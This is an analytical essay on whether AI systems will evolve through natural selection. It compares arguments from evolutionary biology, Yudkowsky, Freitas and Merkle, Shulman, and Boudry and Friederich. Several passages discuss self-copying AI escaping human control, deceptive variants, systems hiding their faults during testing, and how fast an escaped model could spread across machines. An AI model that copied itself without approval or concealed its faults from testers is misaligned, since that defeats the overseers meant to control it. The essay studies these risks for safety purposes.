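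AI systems can also take working parts from unrelated systems, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages. Another comparison is with cancer, which can use developmental programs already in the patient's genome. An AI system with access to public code could add a function that people had already written and tested. Developers exchange parts of models too. They can put learned changes into an adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, or merge the weights of several models into one. A system that found the 20-part mechanism from the earlier example in a code library wouldn't have to assemble it one part at a time. It would still have to make the mechanism work with the rest of its program, which can be difficult.

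Finally, an AI system can design changes instead of waiting for accidents. Remmelt Ellen's *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* quotes figures that Yudkowsky gave in 2007 for evolution by random mutation. With 10⁻⁸ copying errors per base in each generation, a population of a million may wait about a hundred generations for a particular mutation. A mutation that gives its bearers 3% more offspring has only about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, since most new mutations die out by chance while they are rare, so a successful one comes along about once in 1,700 generations. A programmer who knows the change would help can make it in every copy on the same day.

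AI systems are beginning to do some of this work. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine generate new code, test it and build on the changes that succeed, though people still run them in closed test environments. However, the more a system's successors are designed, the more they depend on the designer's goals. A system with the goal of staying safe could use the same methods to search for safer successors. Design therefore makes evolution faster, but it doesn't by itself make selfish traits more likely to spread.

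### The idea of a major transition

The subtitle of *Evolvable AI* warns of "a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made the term "major transition" famous in a 1995 book about the rare occasions when evolution began to work differently. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years.

Some major evolutionary transitions changed how information is stored and passed on, as human language did. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes these from transitions that also produced a new, higher-level unit of selection. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes this second kind as changes in the units of evolution themselves. For instance, when single cells gave rise to animals, selection began to act on whole animals, and most of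 an animal's cells could no longer leave descendants on their own.

According to The Brighter Side of News, the authors see early signs of both kinds of change in AI. Adapters and instructions for merging models are new ways to pass on information, and teams of AI agents are starting to work as units. The evidence for new kinds of inheritance is fairly good, since developers already use these methods. The evidence for a new unit of selection is weaker, because a company can still replace individual agents within a team. The team would become a unit of selection if developers, or the agents, copied or dropped whole teams depending on their success.

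The authors are cautious about the claim and don't say the transition has happened. They use the phrase "Life 2.0" for what might follow. In the institute's announcement, Szathmáry goes further, warning that evolvable AI may replace or at least dominate humans. A major transition doesn't have to end that way. Bacteria are still everywhere, long after the first animals appeared, and many live inside animals. To show that humans would lose out, the authors need a further argument about what evolving AI systems would do to us.

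### Danger before human-level intelligence

Many warnings about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of intellectual work. A common argument is that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to survive and gain power because both help with almost any goal. Boudry points out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that natural selection can produce these behaviors without such reasoning. It has produced aggressive and self-preserving creatures that understand nothing about goals.

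Müller and his co-authors give the example of rabies, a virus that has no brain but alters the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. Humans also have weaknesses that much simpler things can exploit, such as our strong appetite for sugar and our brains' response to THC, a compound made by the cannabis plant. Müller and his co-authors think language models can already exploit our desire for affection and attention. A system that did so wouldn't need a body to influence what people do.

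*Robot Evolution* makes a similar point about machines with bodies. Robots that evolve and have the intelligence of animals could cause serious harm through physical force, and large numbers of simple robots might cooperate as ants and wasps do.

Organisms can also cause a catastrophe without manipulating anyone. When cyanobacteria evolved photosynthesis, they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects a comparable conflict over resources between AI systems and humans, because both depend on things like energy and an efficient self-replicating system would eventually take what people need to survive.

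These cases show that harm doesn't require great intelligence, but they don't make it likely that a simple AI system could overpower humanity. Rabies kills many people without threatening the species, and its ability to manipulate mammals evolved over a long history with them. AI systems have a different head start, since developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. The argument about resources depends on uninterrupted growth. A system that doubled every week would go from one copy to more than a million in 20 weeks, but it would need a million suitable computers, and their owners could notice the lost capacity and shut them down. As long as people provide the electricity and repair the machines, a system that harms them also endangers its own supplies. A virus can survive its host's death only if it has already reached another host, and an AI system that depends on human industry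 has no substitute for it.

The authors propose safeguards against uncontrolled reproduction, which they see as the main danger. They want AI systems to need human approval before deploying or hosting themselves, and developers to track adapters and merges as genetic material. They also want routine tests to penalise deception, so that deceptive variants lose their advantage. According to the institute, the authors think that central control of reproduction must be complete, since any gap would favour the variants best able to escape. That is difficult when people can already download the weights of many models. Incomplete control might still gain time with weaker models, though, and the authors consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe.

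### Selection inside a single system

Müller and his co-authors, like Hendrycks, are mainly concerned with many AI systems that compete. Remmelt Ellen and his mentor, Forrest Landry, think that having one well-designed system with no rivals wouldn't be safer, because selection would act on the system's parts.

The argument in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* concerns "fully autonomous AI", a hypothetical system that could keep itself going without humans or any other organic life. It has these steps:

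1. Hardware wears out, so the system must replace each part after some number of years.
2. Since no humans are involved, the system's other parts have to produce the replacements.
3. The parts contain different variants. They hold different software, and their circuits vary at a microscopic scale because no manufacturing process is exact.
4. Some variants are better than others at maintaining and reproducing the hardware that contains them.
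5. Those variants persist and become more common.

Ellen calls these stable differences "code", whether they are digital or physical, so even a single machine contains a population. For example, a system might run two versions of a program for its cooling fans, one of which makes the fans last longer but releases more heat into a nearby river. Unless something corrects the difference, more and more of the working fans will use that version, even if the system never compares the two. Ellen fears that many such effects would together make the world better for hardware and eventually unliveable for humans. On this view, Hendrycks is roughly right about selfishness but overlooks these processes within a system.

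Ellen argues that anyone who denies such a system would evolve must assume that none of its quadrillions of variants ever had any fitness advantage at all. That assumption would be absurd, but an advantage could exist and still be too small to matter. The danger depends on selection being strong enough to override the system's design.

Yudkowsky also gives a figure of 768 generations as the average time for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread through a population of 100,000. The time is inversely proportional to the advantage, so a gene with a 0.003% advantage would take about 768,000 generations. If each generation is a hardware part that lasts five years, the two variants would take about 3,800 years and 3.8 million years to spread. If the variant is in software that the system copies every minute, one with a 3% advantage would take over in about 13 hours. Ellen's argument covers all these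 cases, but they would call for very different degrees of concern.

The system could also find and correct the variant's copies. As with the corner-cutting system that risked detection, the variant then spreads only if its advantage exceeds its losses from correction. While still rare, a variant with a 3% advantage dies out if the system corrects more than about 3% of its copies in each generation.

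Much of the variation in hardware may not be heritable either. A microscopic flaw might make one chip last longer than its neighbours, but a factory that works from a master design won't put the same flaw in the replacement. Some theorists would still count the survival of the better chips as evolution. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce, provided that their interactions with the environment change which variants remain. Under that definition, Ellen's parts could evolve even if their replacements didn't inherit their flaws. We would still need to know how much such evolution could change what the system does.

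Ellen's case is stronger for software that learns. A system can repair a damaged file by comparing it with a clean copy, but a learning system is supposed to change, and comparing it with an earlier copy doesn't reveal which changes are dangerous. Ellen also objects to treating fitness as a constant. The gene variant behind sickle-cell disease protects carriers against malaria, so it is useful where malaria is common and harmful elsewhere. (Malaria is caused by a parasite, not a virus as Ellen says, but the example still holds.) A change that looks harmless during an inspection could likewise become an advantage when conditions shift. But shifting conditions can also weaken selection. For example, a variant that gains 3% in one generation and loses 3% in the next ends up slightly rarer than it began.

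### Ellen's exchange with critics

Readers raised several of these problems in the comments under the post. One agreed that a very large system might eventually serve only its own propagation, but expected the pressure to be so weak, and a superintelligent system so good at removing errors, that the effect might be too small to measure before the sun explodes. Ellen replied that life took 3.4 billion years to produce a species capable of destroying itself, slightly less time than the sun has left, and that AI would evolve much faster, but called calculating the actual rates "above my paygrade". AI could take longer than the 3.4 billion years that Ellen treats as an initial upper limit, because nobody was trying to keep early life as it was, and a system that removed nearly all new variants could change far more slowly.

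Another reader suggested that the system could keep its goals in a fixed core, with enough identical copies to correct one another, and leave the learning to tools that the core controlled. Ellen had argued in the post that any such controller would need a second controller to correct its errors, and so on without end. The reader answered that redundancy removes the need for further controllers, since a damaged copy can be repaired from the others. This seems right for damage to the core, but the core might still not understand everything its tools were doing. Ellen doubts that any controller could follow how so many changing parts affect the world.

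The same reader asked why a system with no rivals would evolve at all, since it could choose its own changes. Ellen replied that a single system is really a changing population of connected parts, and that its controller couldn't detect every variant spreading among them. But the variants would win only if the controller missed enough of them, for long enough, that selection spread them faster than the controller could correct them.

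Cancer shows that natural selection can happen within a single body. Human cells divide and mutate, and a cell that escapes the normal limits on division can leave more descendants than its neighbours. Most people still live for decades before any cancer becomes dangerous, because the body repairs DNA and destroys many abnormal cells. Each child also begins from a single cell, so a parent's tumour almost never reaches the next generation. A fully autonomous AI could try to limit evolution in a similar way by regularly rebuilding itself from a protected master copy, but it would lose whatever it had learned since it made the copy.

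## The case that exact copying and an initial filter prevent evolution

When a computer copies a file, it can compare the copy with the original and start again if the two differ. Developers can also test many versions of an AI system and release only one. If they released one version and had every copy checked, every machine would run the same system, so no copy would have an inherited advantage over any other and natural selection could not occur.

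Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full. Yudkowsky's essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) supplied most of the theory. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) had already described how to design a machine that copies itself but can't evolve. People on internet forums later applied the point about exact copying to AI.

### Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptation

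Yudkowsky was replying to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Metzger's reason was that limited resources always produce selection pressure among competitors that can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves out how much pressure there would be. In his view, evolution will produce complex adaptations if a population has all of these properties:

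1. Its members replicate.
2. They differ substantially in their characteristics.
3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The characteristics and the reproduction stay correlated.
5. Characteristics pass accurately down a long line of descendants.
6. New births frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All this remains true through many repetitions.

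The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, with the word "substantially" added. The others concern accuracy and time, because an adaptation can build on an earlier one only if the earlier one has spread and is still intact. In the example that Ellen borrowed, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread.

Companies have some of these properties. They compete, run out of money and occasionally spin off new companies. But a company's character depends heavily on the people who run it, and they can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company doesn't much resemble its ancestor from four generations back, the effects of selection can accumulate over only about four generations, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost.

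Selection can happen without inheritance, as it does among stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible tonight than one that lasts, so the stars we see are a selected group. But stars don't pass their longevity on to new stars, and astronomers don't expect to find stars with elaborate machinery for burning longer. Similarly, an initial filter on AI systems makes a single change to which systems exist if nothing new happens after release.

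Yudkowsky measures how much such a filter can select in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Whether a company goes bankrupt provides only a handful of bits, while a complex feature of the company may take hundreds to specify. The rest must come from human intelligence. Similarly, a developer who picks the best of 1,000 candidate models adds about 10 bits of selection. That is enough to get 10 parts right in the earlier 20-part mechanism, if each part has an even chance of being right. The complicated abilities of a released model therefore come almost entirely from its design and training rather than from the final choice among candidates.

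He also warns against confusing correlation with covariance. In the simplest form of the Price equation, which leaves out imperfect inheritance, the change in an average trait equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness (an individual's fitness divided by the average). A correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, while a covariance also depends on how far they move. Yudkowsky illustrates this with one quantity that ranges from 0 to 9 and another that ranges only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. (He describes correlation as covariance divided by variance. The correct divisor is the product of the two standard deviations, but his point doesn't depend on it.)

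Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 0 and leaves 50.0001 copies each on average, while the other half has a value of 9 and leaves 50.0009. The correlation between trait and fitness is perfect, yet the average trait value rises only from 4.5 to 4.500036 in one generation, because the covariance is 0.0018. If the two halves left 1 and 99 copies instead, the correlation would still be perfect, but the average would rise from 4.5 to 8.91. So if we knew only that deceitful AI systems always out-copy honest ones, we could predict the direction of change but not its speed.

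The equation also uses relative fitness. A "Frodo gene" that saved its whole species from extinction wouldn't become any more common, since the individuals without it would benefit just as much. Likewise, an AI system that talked a government out of banning AI would gain no advantage over other AI systems.

### Replicators that engineers design not to evolve

Yudkowsky's harder case was nanodevices, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves. They could copy their instructions with digital accuracy for thousands of generations, so they would have the long-range inheritance that companies lack. He thought designers could prevent them from evolving by removing nearly all variation.

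One method came from the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. Its safety guidelines grew out of a workshop on research policy, according to Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*. The slides for the University of York's *Nanotechnology* quote the relevant rule, that a replication error should randomise the device's blueprint. Designers would do this by encrypting the instructions in such a way that one flipped bit scrambles everything the device decrypts. In an ordinary blueprint, a flipped bit might change a single measurement, and the altered device might occasionally work better. In the encrypted version, the same flipped bit produces gibberish and the device builds nothing. Mutations would still occur, but the mutants would leave no descendants. (Designers would have to choose the encryption carefully, since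 with some common types a flipped bit damages only a small part of the decrypted text.)

Freitas and Merkle describe a check with much the same effect. The device calculates a number, called a checksum, from its instructions before it builds a copy. If the number is wrong, the device stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. They add several other rules:

- Replicators should not have sex, because mixing two sets of instructions creates new combinations.
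- The instructions should not be able to grow longer, since added genes have led to major innovations in animal bodies.
- Different kinds of replicator should not be able to exchange instructions.
- Small changes to the design should reliably break it.

Human designs often satisfy the last rule without extra effort. Evolution improves organisms through small mutations, so it tends to produce organisms that small mutations can improve. An engineer can go straight to a precise design that fails if any part is slightly changed. Neural networks are more like organisms in this respect. People routinely round off a model's weights to save memory, and the model often works almost as well, so many small changes to the weights leave a working system. An AI model therefore needs a checksum or encryption to become as brittle as a conventional machine may already be.

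The argument also leaves out much of what an AI agent does. Under Freitas and Merkle's rules, a replicator is less safe if it can learn from its surroundings or pass a versatile memory to its offspring, and an agent that copies its notes along with its weights does both. They also recognise that a designer in a hurry may be tempted to leave out the safeguards, because hardware that can evolve would probably gain abilities faster than hardware that people plan centrally.

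Errors could still spread without any change to the instructions. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way, and a machine might have an equivalent. If a faulty robot arm always builds arms with the same fault, the fault is heritable even though the blueprint is perfect. Yudkowsky accepted this but doubted that it would matter. He imagined a lucky fault that leaves a device with one fewer carbon atom to attach, so that it copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, an advantage of one part in 100 million.

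Such an advantage would take far too long to have a noticeable effect. Devices that doubled in number every 1,000 seconds would outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after 266 doublings, or about three days. By then the faulty type would have gained only about two parts in a million on the original, and the devices would have run out of material long before.

Yudkowsky's sixth condition matters from this point on, because new copies need the space and materials that old ones leave behind. He counts generations by the fraction of the population that has been replaced, so replacing a tenth of the devices counts as a tenth of a generation. Devices made of diamond might hardly ever need replacing. A replicator that can't evolve may still be catastrophic. Yudkowsky imagined nanodevices that eat the whole Earth and then go through less than one further generation before the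 Sun dies. He called this the most frightening thing about them, since nothing interesting would ever happen afterwards.

The most cautious design leaves out self-replication. Elsewhere in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle describe medical nanodevices that a factory would make and a doctor would inject. They doubt that regulators would ever approve devices able to replicate or mutate inside a patient. A company that starts each chatbot instance from its own master files already follows this pattern, because the instances don't copy themselves.

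### How exactly computers copy an AI model

A reader of *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argued that people already copy software perfectly an enormous number of times a day, and that neither cosmic rays nor worn-out hardware will make software evolve, including model weights. Ellen agreed that a flipped bit is easy to correct by comparing it with reference code. *Evolution is dumb and slow right* also agrees, and says new code will come mostly from computation itself. Both sides therefore accept that accidental copying errors are minor, but they disagree about whether learning, redesign and similar processes supply variation instead.

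Suppose a model's files take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A DNA base is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, so the files hold as much data as 4 × 10¹² bases. If computers copied the model at the error rate that Yudkowsky gives for DNA, 10⁻⁸ per base, every copy would contain about 40,000 new errors.

A computer can do far better by checking a hash, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing any part of the file almost always changes the hash. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. The calculation needs four further assumptions:

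- The receiving computer already has the correct hash from a reliable source.
- It checks every copy and deletes those that don't match.
- All damage is accidental, and a damaged file is equally likely to produce any of the possible hashes.
- Half of all transfers damage the file, which is very pessimistic.

A damaged file then passes the check with a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Since intact and damaged files arrive equally often, about one accepted copy in 10⁷⁷ is damaged. Even if every bit in that copy were wrong, the error rate would be about 10⁻⁷⁷ per bit. Ten million computers could each make a million copies a second for a billion years with practically no chance of accepting a damaged one.

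No real procedure is that reliable, because the assumptions will sometimes fail. If a bug caused one computer in a million to skip the check, and one transfer in a thousand damaged the file, about one copy in a billion would be bad, far more than one in 10⁷⁷. Even then, there would be only a 1% chance of any bad copy among ten million, and selection could favour that copy only if it worked and spread better than the others. The hash check also doesn't detect damage that occurs later, while the model is running, although such damage is heritable only if the next copy is made from the damaged version.

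The number of errors also depends on what each computer copies from. Freitas and Merkle list some types of replication that keep every copy close to the original ancestor and others that keep each copy close only to its immediate parent. With the DNA error rate and no checking, the twenty-third copy in a chain would contain about 920,000 errors, while a copy made directly from the master file would contain 40,000, however many copies had come before it.

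A chain of about 23 successive copies is long enough to produce a very large population. If every machine that has the model copies it to one new machine in each round, one copy becomes 8.4 million after 23 doublings and reaches ten million during the next round. Sending one terabyte over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, so the expansion could take a little over five hours (assuming the machines are available and each transfer works the first time). Selection would have few generations in which to act. If a variant with a 3% advantage appeared in one of the 1,024 copies present after the tenth doubling, its share would grow only from one copy in 1,024 to about one in 700 by the end.

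However, the resource limit is weaker protection with software than with diamond nanodevices, because people can erase software easily. If owners wiped 1% of the ten million machines each day and other copies moved in, a generation would take 100 days, and the 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example would take about 210 years. If every copy lasted an hour, the 768 generations would take 32 days. With turnover that fast, the protection would have to come from the lack of variation.

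### Why an AI system might check its own copies

The argument so far relies on people to check the copies, but an AI system that copied itself without permission might have its own reason to check them. If the system has a goal and understands that its copies will act on their own, it should expect a copy with a different goal to work towards something else, perhaps against it. It can avoid this by checking each copy's hash, which takes little computation.

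Error correction would be good enough to keep copies almost exact. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* cites John von Neumann's theorem about computers made from unreliable parts. If each part fails less often than some fixed threshold, adding a moderate number of extra parts can bring the error rate of the whole computer exponentially close to zero. Suppose a computer stores three copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with an independent probability of 1 in 10,000, the vote is wrong about 3 times in 100 million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 billion. Humans have some error correction but not nearly enough to reach the threshold in everything they do, whereas an AI system that designed itself could use as much as it needed.

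*AGI and Lock-in* extends the idea to millions or even billions of years. Over that time, digital error correction would make errors in a system's stored goals extremely unlikely, and the system could keep many separate copies of those goals. If this is right, the danger may be too little evolution, since a system with bad goals would keep them and selection would never replace it with anything better.

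The argument assumes that the system has stable goals and cares what its copies do. A language model that is following a user's instruction to install itself on another machine may not care. A system that does care might also want its successors to be more capable. It would then change them on purpose, and it couldn't use a hash to check whether the changes had preserved its goals.

Checking also takes time, which gives an advantage to variants that skip it. If a computer calculates hashes at one gigabyte a second, checking a terabyte takes 1,000 seconds, while transferring it takes 800. Even if the computer does both at once, a variant that skipped the check could make five copies in the time that the others made four. Accidental errors would almost never produce such a variant while the check was working, but a developer or an AI system in a race could produce one in an afternoon.

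### Eigen's error threshold

Copying can also be too inaccurate for adaptation. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated the error rate above which copying mistakes replace the best variant with a mix of inferior ones.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose the best sequence has L symbols, all of which matter, and each copied symbol is wrong with probability u. A whole copy is exact with probability (1 − u)ᴸ. Suppose also that the best sequence multiplies σ times as fast as its altered copies, and that altered copies never turn back into the original. The best sequence can hold its place only if

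σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1, or approximately L < ln σ / u

If σ is 2 and one symbol in 10,000 is copied incorrectly, selection can maintain a sequence of at most about 6,900 symbols. Reducing the error rate tenfold allows a sequence ten times as long. RNA viruses face a similar practical limit on genome size, which some have exceeded in part by proofreading their copies.

For the one-terabyte model, with σ again equal to 2, the error rate would have to be below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ per bit. The error rate of DNA copying would be far too high if every bit mattered, although a model's tolerance for small changes makes the true limit less strict. At 10⁻¹⁴ errors per bit, the model would be well within the limit, but about one copy in 13 would still contain a new error. Filling ten million machines would then produce about 800,000 errors on which selection could act. Digital storage alone therefore doesn't rule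 out evolution through accidental copying errors, but the hash check does, because it takes the error rate far below the level at which new variants appear.

Accurate copying therefore has two opposite effects. It cuts off the supply of accidental variants, but it also meets the fifth of Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptation, high-fidelity inheritance. If useful changes arise in some other way, a computer that copies exactly will preserve them indefinitely, which a company can't do because it fails that condition.

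AI systems may come closer to Eigen's limit when one model learns from another's output instead of receiving its weights. *The Singularity Has an Eigen Limit*, a post that LessWrong rejected under its rule against text written with language models, compares AlphaZero with models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output. AlphaZero improved by training on games it played against itself, because the rules of the game determined who had won. Models trained on their predecessors' output can deteriorate within a few generations as rare kinds of output vanish. The comparison with Eigen's limit is loose, as the post admits, because a network has no fixed error rate per symbol and the deterioration has simpler explanations. It still shows that copying an AI can be very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on what passes from one generation to the next.

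### Why exact copying isn't enough without the filter

Exact copying doesn't rule out selection, though people sometimes conclude that it does for software. The replicator equation assumes exact copying, and in the Price equation exact copying leaves the selection term unchanged.

Suppose two companies each release one model, each model starts on half of ten million machines, and every copy is perfect. If the second model gains 1% a month on the first, it will be on 53% of the machines after a year and 77% after ten years. Selection will have made the second model's traits more common, and will have done so more reliably than if some of its copies had been faulty.

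Following earlier theorists, Freitas and Merkle call replicators "units of evolution" if they multiply, produce offspring of their own kind and sometimes produce offspring that vary. Replicators that never vary when copied are only "units of selection". Computer viruses are a familiar example. *The Selfish Machine* treats them as a marginal case of natural selection, because the most infectious ones survive but often don't mutate. Viruses that don't mutate can still be harmful.

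Exact copying therefore prevents selection among the copies only if they all begin the same. The initial filter removes the variation that exists at the start, and exact copying prevents more from appearing.

| | Copying is exact | Copying makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| **One variant passes the filter** | The copies have no heritable differences, so there is no selection among them | New variants appear, and cumulative selection is possible below Eigen's limit |
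| **Several variants pass the filter** | One-step selection continues until the fittest variant has taken over | Selection acts on both the old variants and the new ones |

The argument holds only for the case in the top left corner of the table. Even there, it applies only to the copied files, not to what the copies later learn or write for themselves.

The initial filter can prevent evolution without making the systems safe. It only has to leave a single variant to prevent evolution, so a developer could choose one at random, but safety depends on choosing a good one. Exact copying makes that choice more important, because every copy will have any flaw that the tests miss. If ten million independently built systems each had a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, about 100,000 of them would have it. If they were all copies of one such system, there would be a 99% chance that none had the flaw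 and a 1% chance that all ten million did.

A filter that leaves one variant in each company may still leave many variants worldwide. In the earlier example, a type with a 10% advantage grew from a tenth of the population to half in about 23 generations. One copy would take at least that long to fill most of ten million machines. If a tenth of the initial copies belong to such a type, even the brief expansion that Yudkowsky's argument allows is long enough for selection to have a large effect.

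Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) comes closest to combining the filter with exact copying, and its conclusions show where the combination stops working. It discusses brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An owner could save an emulation, put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and then make any number of copies of the version that proved loyal. Because the copies would start to change as they had different experiences, the owner could delete each one after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh copy of the saved version.

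This would be very effective within one lineage. Shulman imagines billions of copies staffing an entire army or police force without drifting from their original loyalties. It would work best if the emulations accepted their own deletion. He expects groups of related emulations with that attitude, which he calls superorganisms, to do well because they could also be more productive.

But superorganisms would still compete with one another. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of computing power, even a modest gain in productivity would allow one superorganism to outbid the others for machines. Each would be under pressure to try riskier changes to its software, including some that might alter its values or drive it insane. Superorganisms could therefore change and replace one another even if the copies within each were identical at every moment. Shulman thought this would continue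 unless global governance became strong enough to control it, and he suggested that superorganisms might create such governance themselves to escape the competition.

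## The case that AI is bred rather than naturally selected

Exact copying can't prevent selection among AI systems that differ from the start, such as the models of rival companies. In *The Selfish Machine* (Philosophical Studies, 2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give a different reason to doubt that selection will make AI dangerous. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that the systems will therefore be selfish, because people decide which systems spread and mostly want ones that do as they are told.

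Dogs are the main example in this argument. Dogs vary, puppies partly inherit their parents' temperament, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Many breeds have nevertheless become gentle and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

This argument allows for variation and repeated selection, so it fails in different circumstances from the exact-copying argument. Suppose a company releases a new model every week, always building on whichever recent model was most obedient. Boudry and Friederich would expect this cumulative selection to make the models still more obedient. Now suppose a model escapes and fills a thousand machines with identical copies of itself, checking the hash of each one. Nobody is breeding it now, but it has no variants for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich say that escaped systems would begin to evolve only if something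 also made them vary.

### Darwinian spaces

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith treated natural selection as a matter of degree, whereas people usually treat Lewontin's conditions as a test that a population passes or fails. He placed every population in a space whose dimensions are features such as how exactly its members copy themselves. Paradigm cases of natural selection lie in one region of this space, and marginal cases lie further away. Empires are marginal, for example, because they grow at different rates but it is hard to say when one has reproduced.

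In a paradigm case, as Boudry and Friederich describe it, copying is accurate but allows some mutations. Individuals inherit their features from a few parents, and most changes are small. Success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Only specialised cells, such as eggs and sperm, have descendants in later generations. The fitness landscape, an imaginary map of all possible designs in which height represents fitness, is fairly smooth. A small change in design therefore makes a small difference to fitness, so a population can climb step by step.

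Boudry and Friederich discuss dogs and AI systems at some length but mention bacteria only as organisms that exchange genes. The other entries for bacteria below come from general biology.

| | Bacteria | Dog breeds | Commercial language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How exact is copying? | Very exact, with occasional mutations | Exact for each gene, but every litter mixes two parents | Almost perfect between instances, but a new model may have entirely new weights |
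| How smooth is the fitness landscape? | Fairly smooth, since many mutations have small effects | Fairly smooth for traits such as size | Smooth for small changes to the weights, less so for new designs |
| Do only specialised parts reproduce? | No, any cell can have descendants | Yes, eggs and sperm | Yes, if every instance starts from the same master files |
| Does success depend on the individual's own features? | Largely | Partly, since breeds also go in and out of fashion | Partly, since price and brand also matter |
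| Where do inherited features come from? | One parent cell, and sometimes unrelated cells | Two parents | Earlier models, rivals' ideas and published research |
| Who does the selecting? | Usually nobody | Breeders and owners | Developers, customers and regulators |

In one respect, language models are closer to the paradigm than bacteria are, because a company that starts every chatbot from its master files has something like a separate germ line, which bacteria lack. Distance from the paradigm also doesn't always make selection less effective. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements across lineages, but bacteria share genes across lineages too, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread.

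The last row, who does the selecting, matters most to their argument. It isn't one of the dimensions they list from Godfrey-Smith, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used similar dimensions to describe human culture. He thought that languages, laws and other traditions had become less Darwinian as people began to redesign them consciously instead of just imitating one another.

Selection is "less Darwinian" when it favours what a breeder wants, but it isn't necessarily weaker. A breeder who lets only the calmest tenth of a litter reproduce applies far more selection than most animals would face in a forest.

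### What breeders control

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeding because his readers already knew what it could do. He distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals without any plan for the breed. Both meet Lewontin's conditions, as does natural selection.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Commercial AI is more fully domesticated than cats. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 didn't bring it about by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

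Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's conditions, which also cover dog breeding, to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, but he infers that it will make them selfish from what happens to wild animals, where nobody chooses which ones reproduce. This is a sound objection to inferring selfishness directly from Lewontin's conditions. It doesn't refute Hendrycks's separate claim that firms under competitive pressure will choose ruthless agents, because breeders can select for ruthlessness too.

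Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders can also spread traits they never wanted. Pugs often have trouble breathing because breeders who chose flat faces also got narrow airways. Programmers may likewise spread unwanted traits when they copy a whole model for its coding ability.

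They also object to calling the products of breeding selfish. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them, and saying that the dogs' genes manipulate people by producing such ears adds nothing to that explanation. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness makes this kind of description easy to give, because it concerns effects and not motives. The description may still be useful when people are mistaken about what they are choosing. A spaniel's owner can see the ears, but someone who keeps using a chatbot because it seems truthful may be wrong about whether it is.

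### Whether competition makes breeders careless

Boudry and Friederich use the history of two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power, to answer the objection that a company that prefers safe systems might still release unsafe ones because its rivals are ahead. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear safety standards rose, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode them. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources.

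The airline example may not apply to AI. Passengers on an unsafe plane are themselves in danger, so they have good reason to avoid careless airlines. When a firm uses an AI agent to cut its costs, the harm may fall on other people. Liability law can make the firm pay for some of that harm, as it did with Pan Am, and Boudry and Friederich say their optimism depends on consumer preferences, regulation and liability.

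Boudry and Friederich raise two further difficulties for their own argument. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Engineers also understand planes and reactors much better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that neither difficulty gives selfish systems an advantage. Wide use exposes a system to many kinds of tests and rules, and farmers bred plants and animals successfully for millennia without knowing about genes. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again and made a potato variety poisonous.

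A capable system might also hide its faults during tests, as Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, since a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to increase gradually over many generations while developers failed to select against it.

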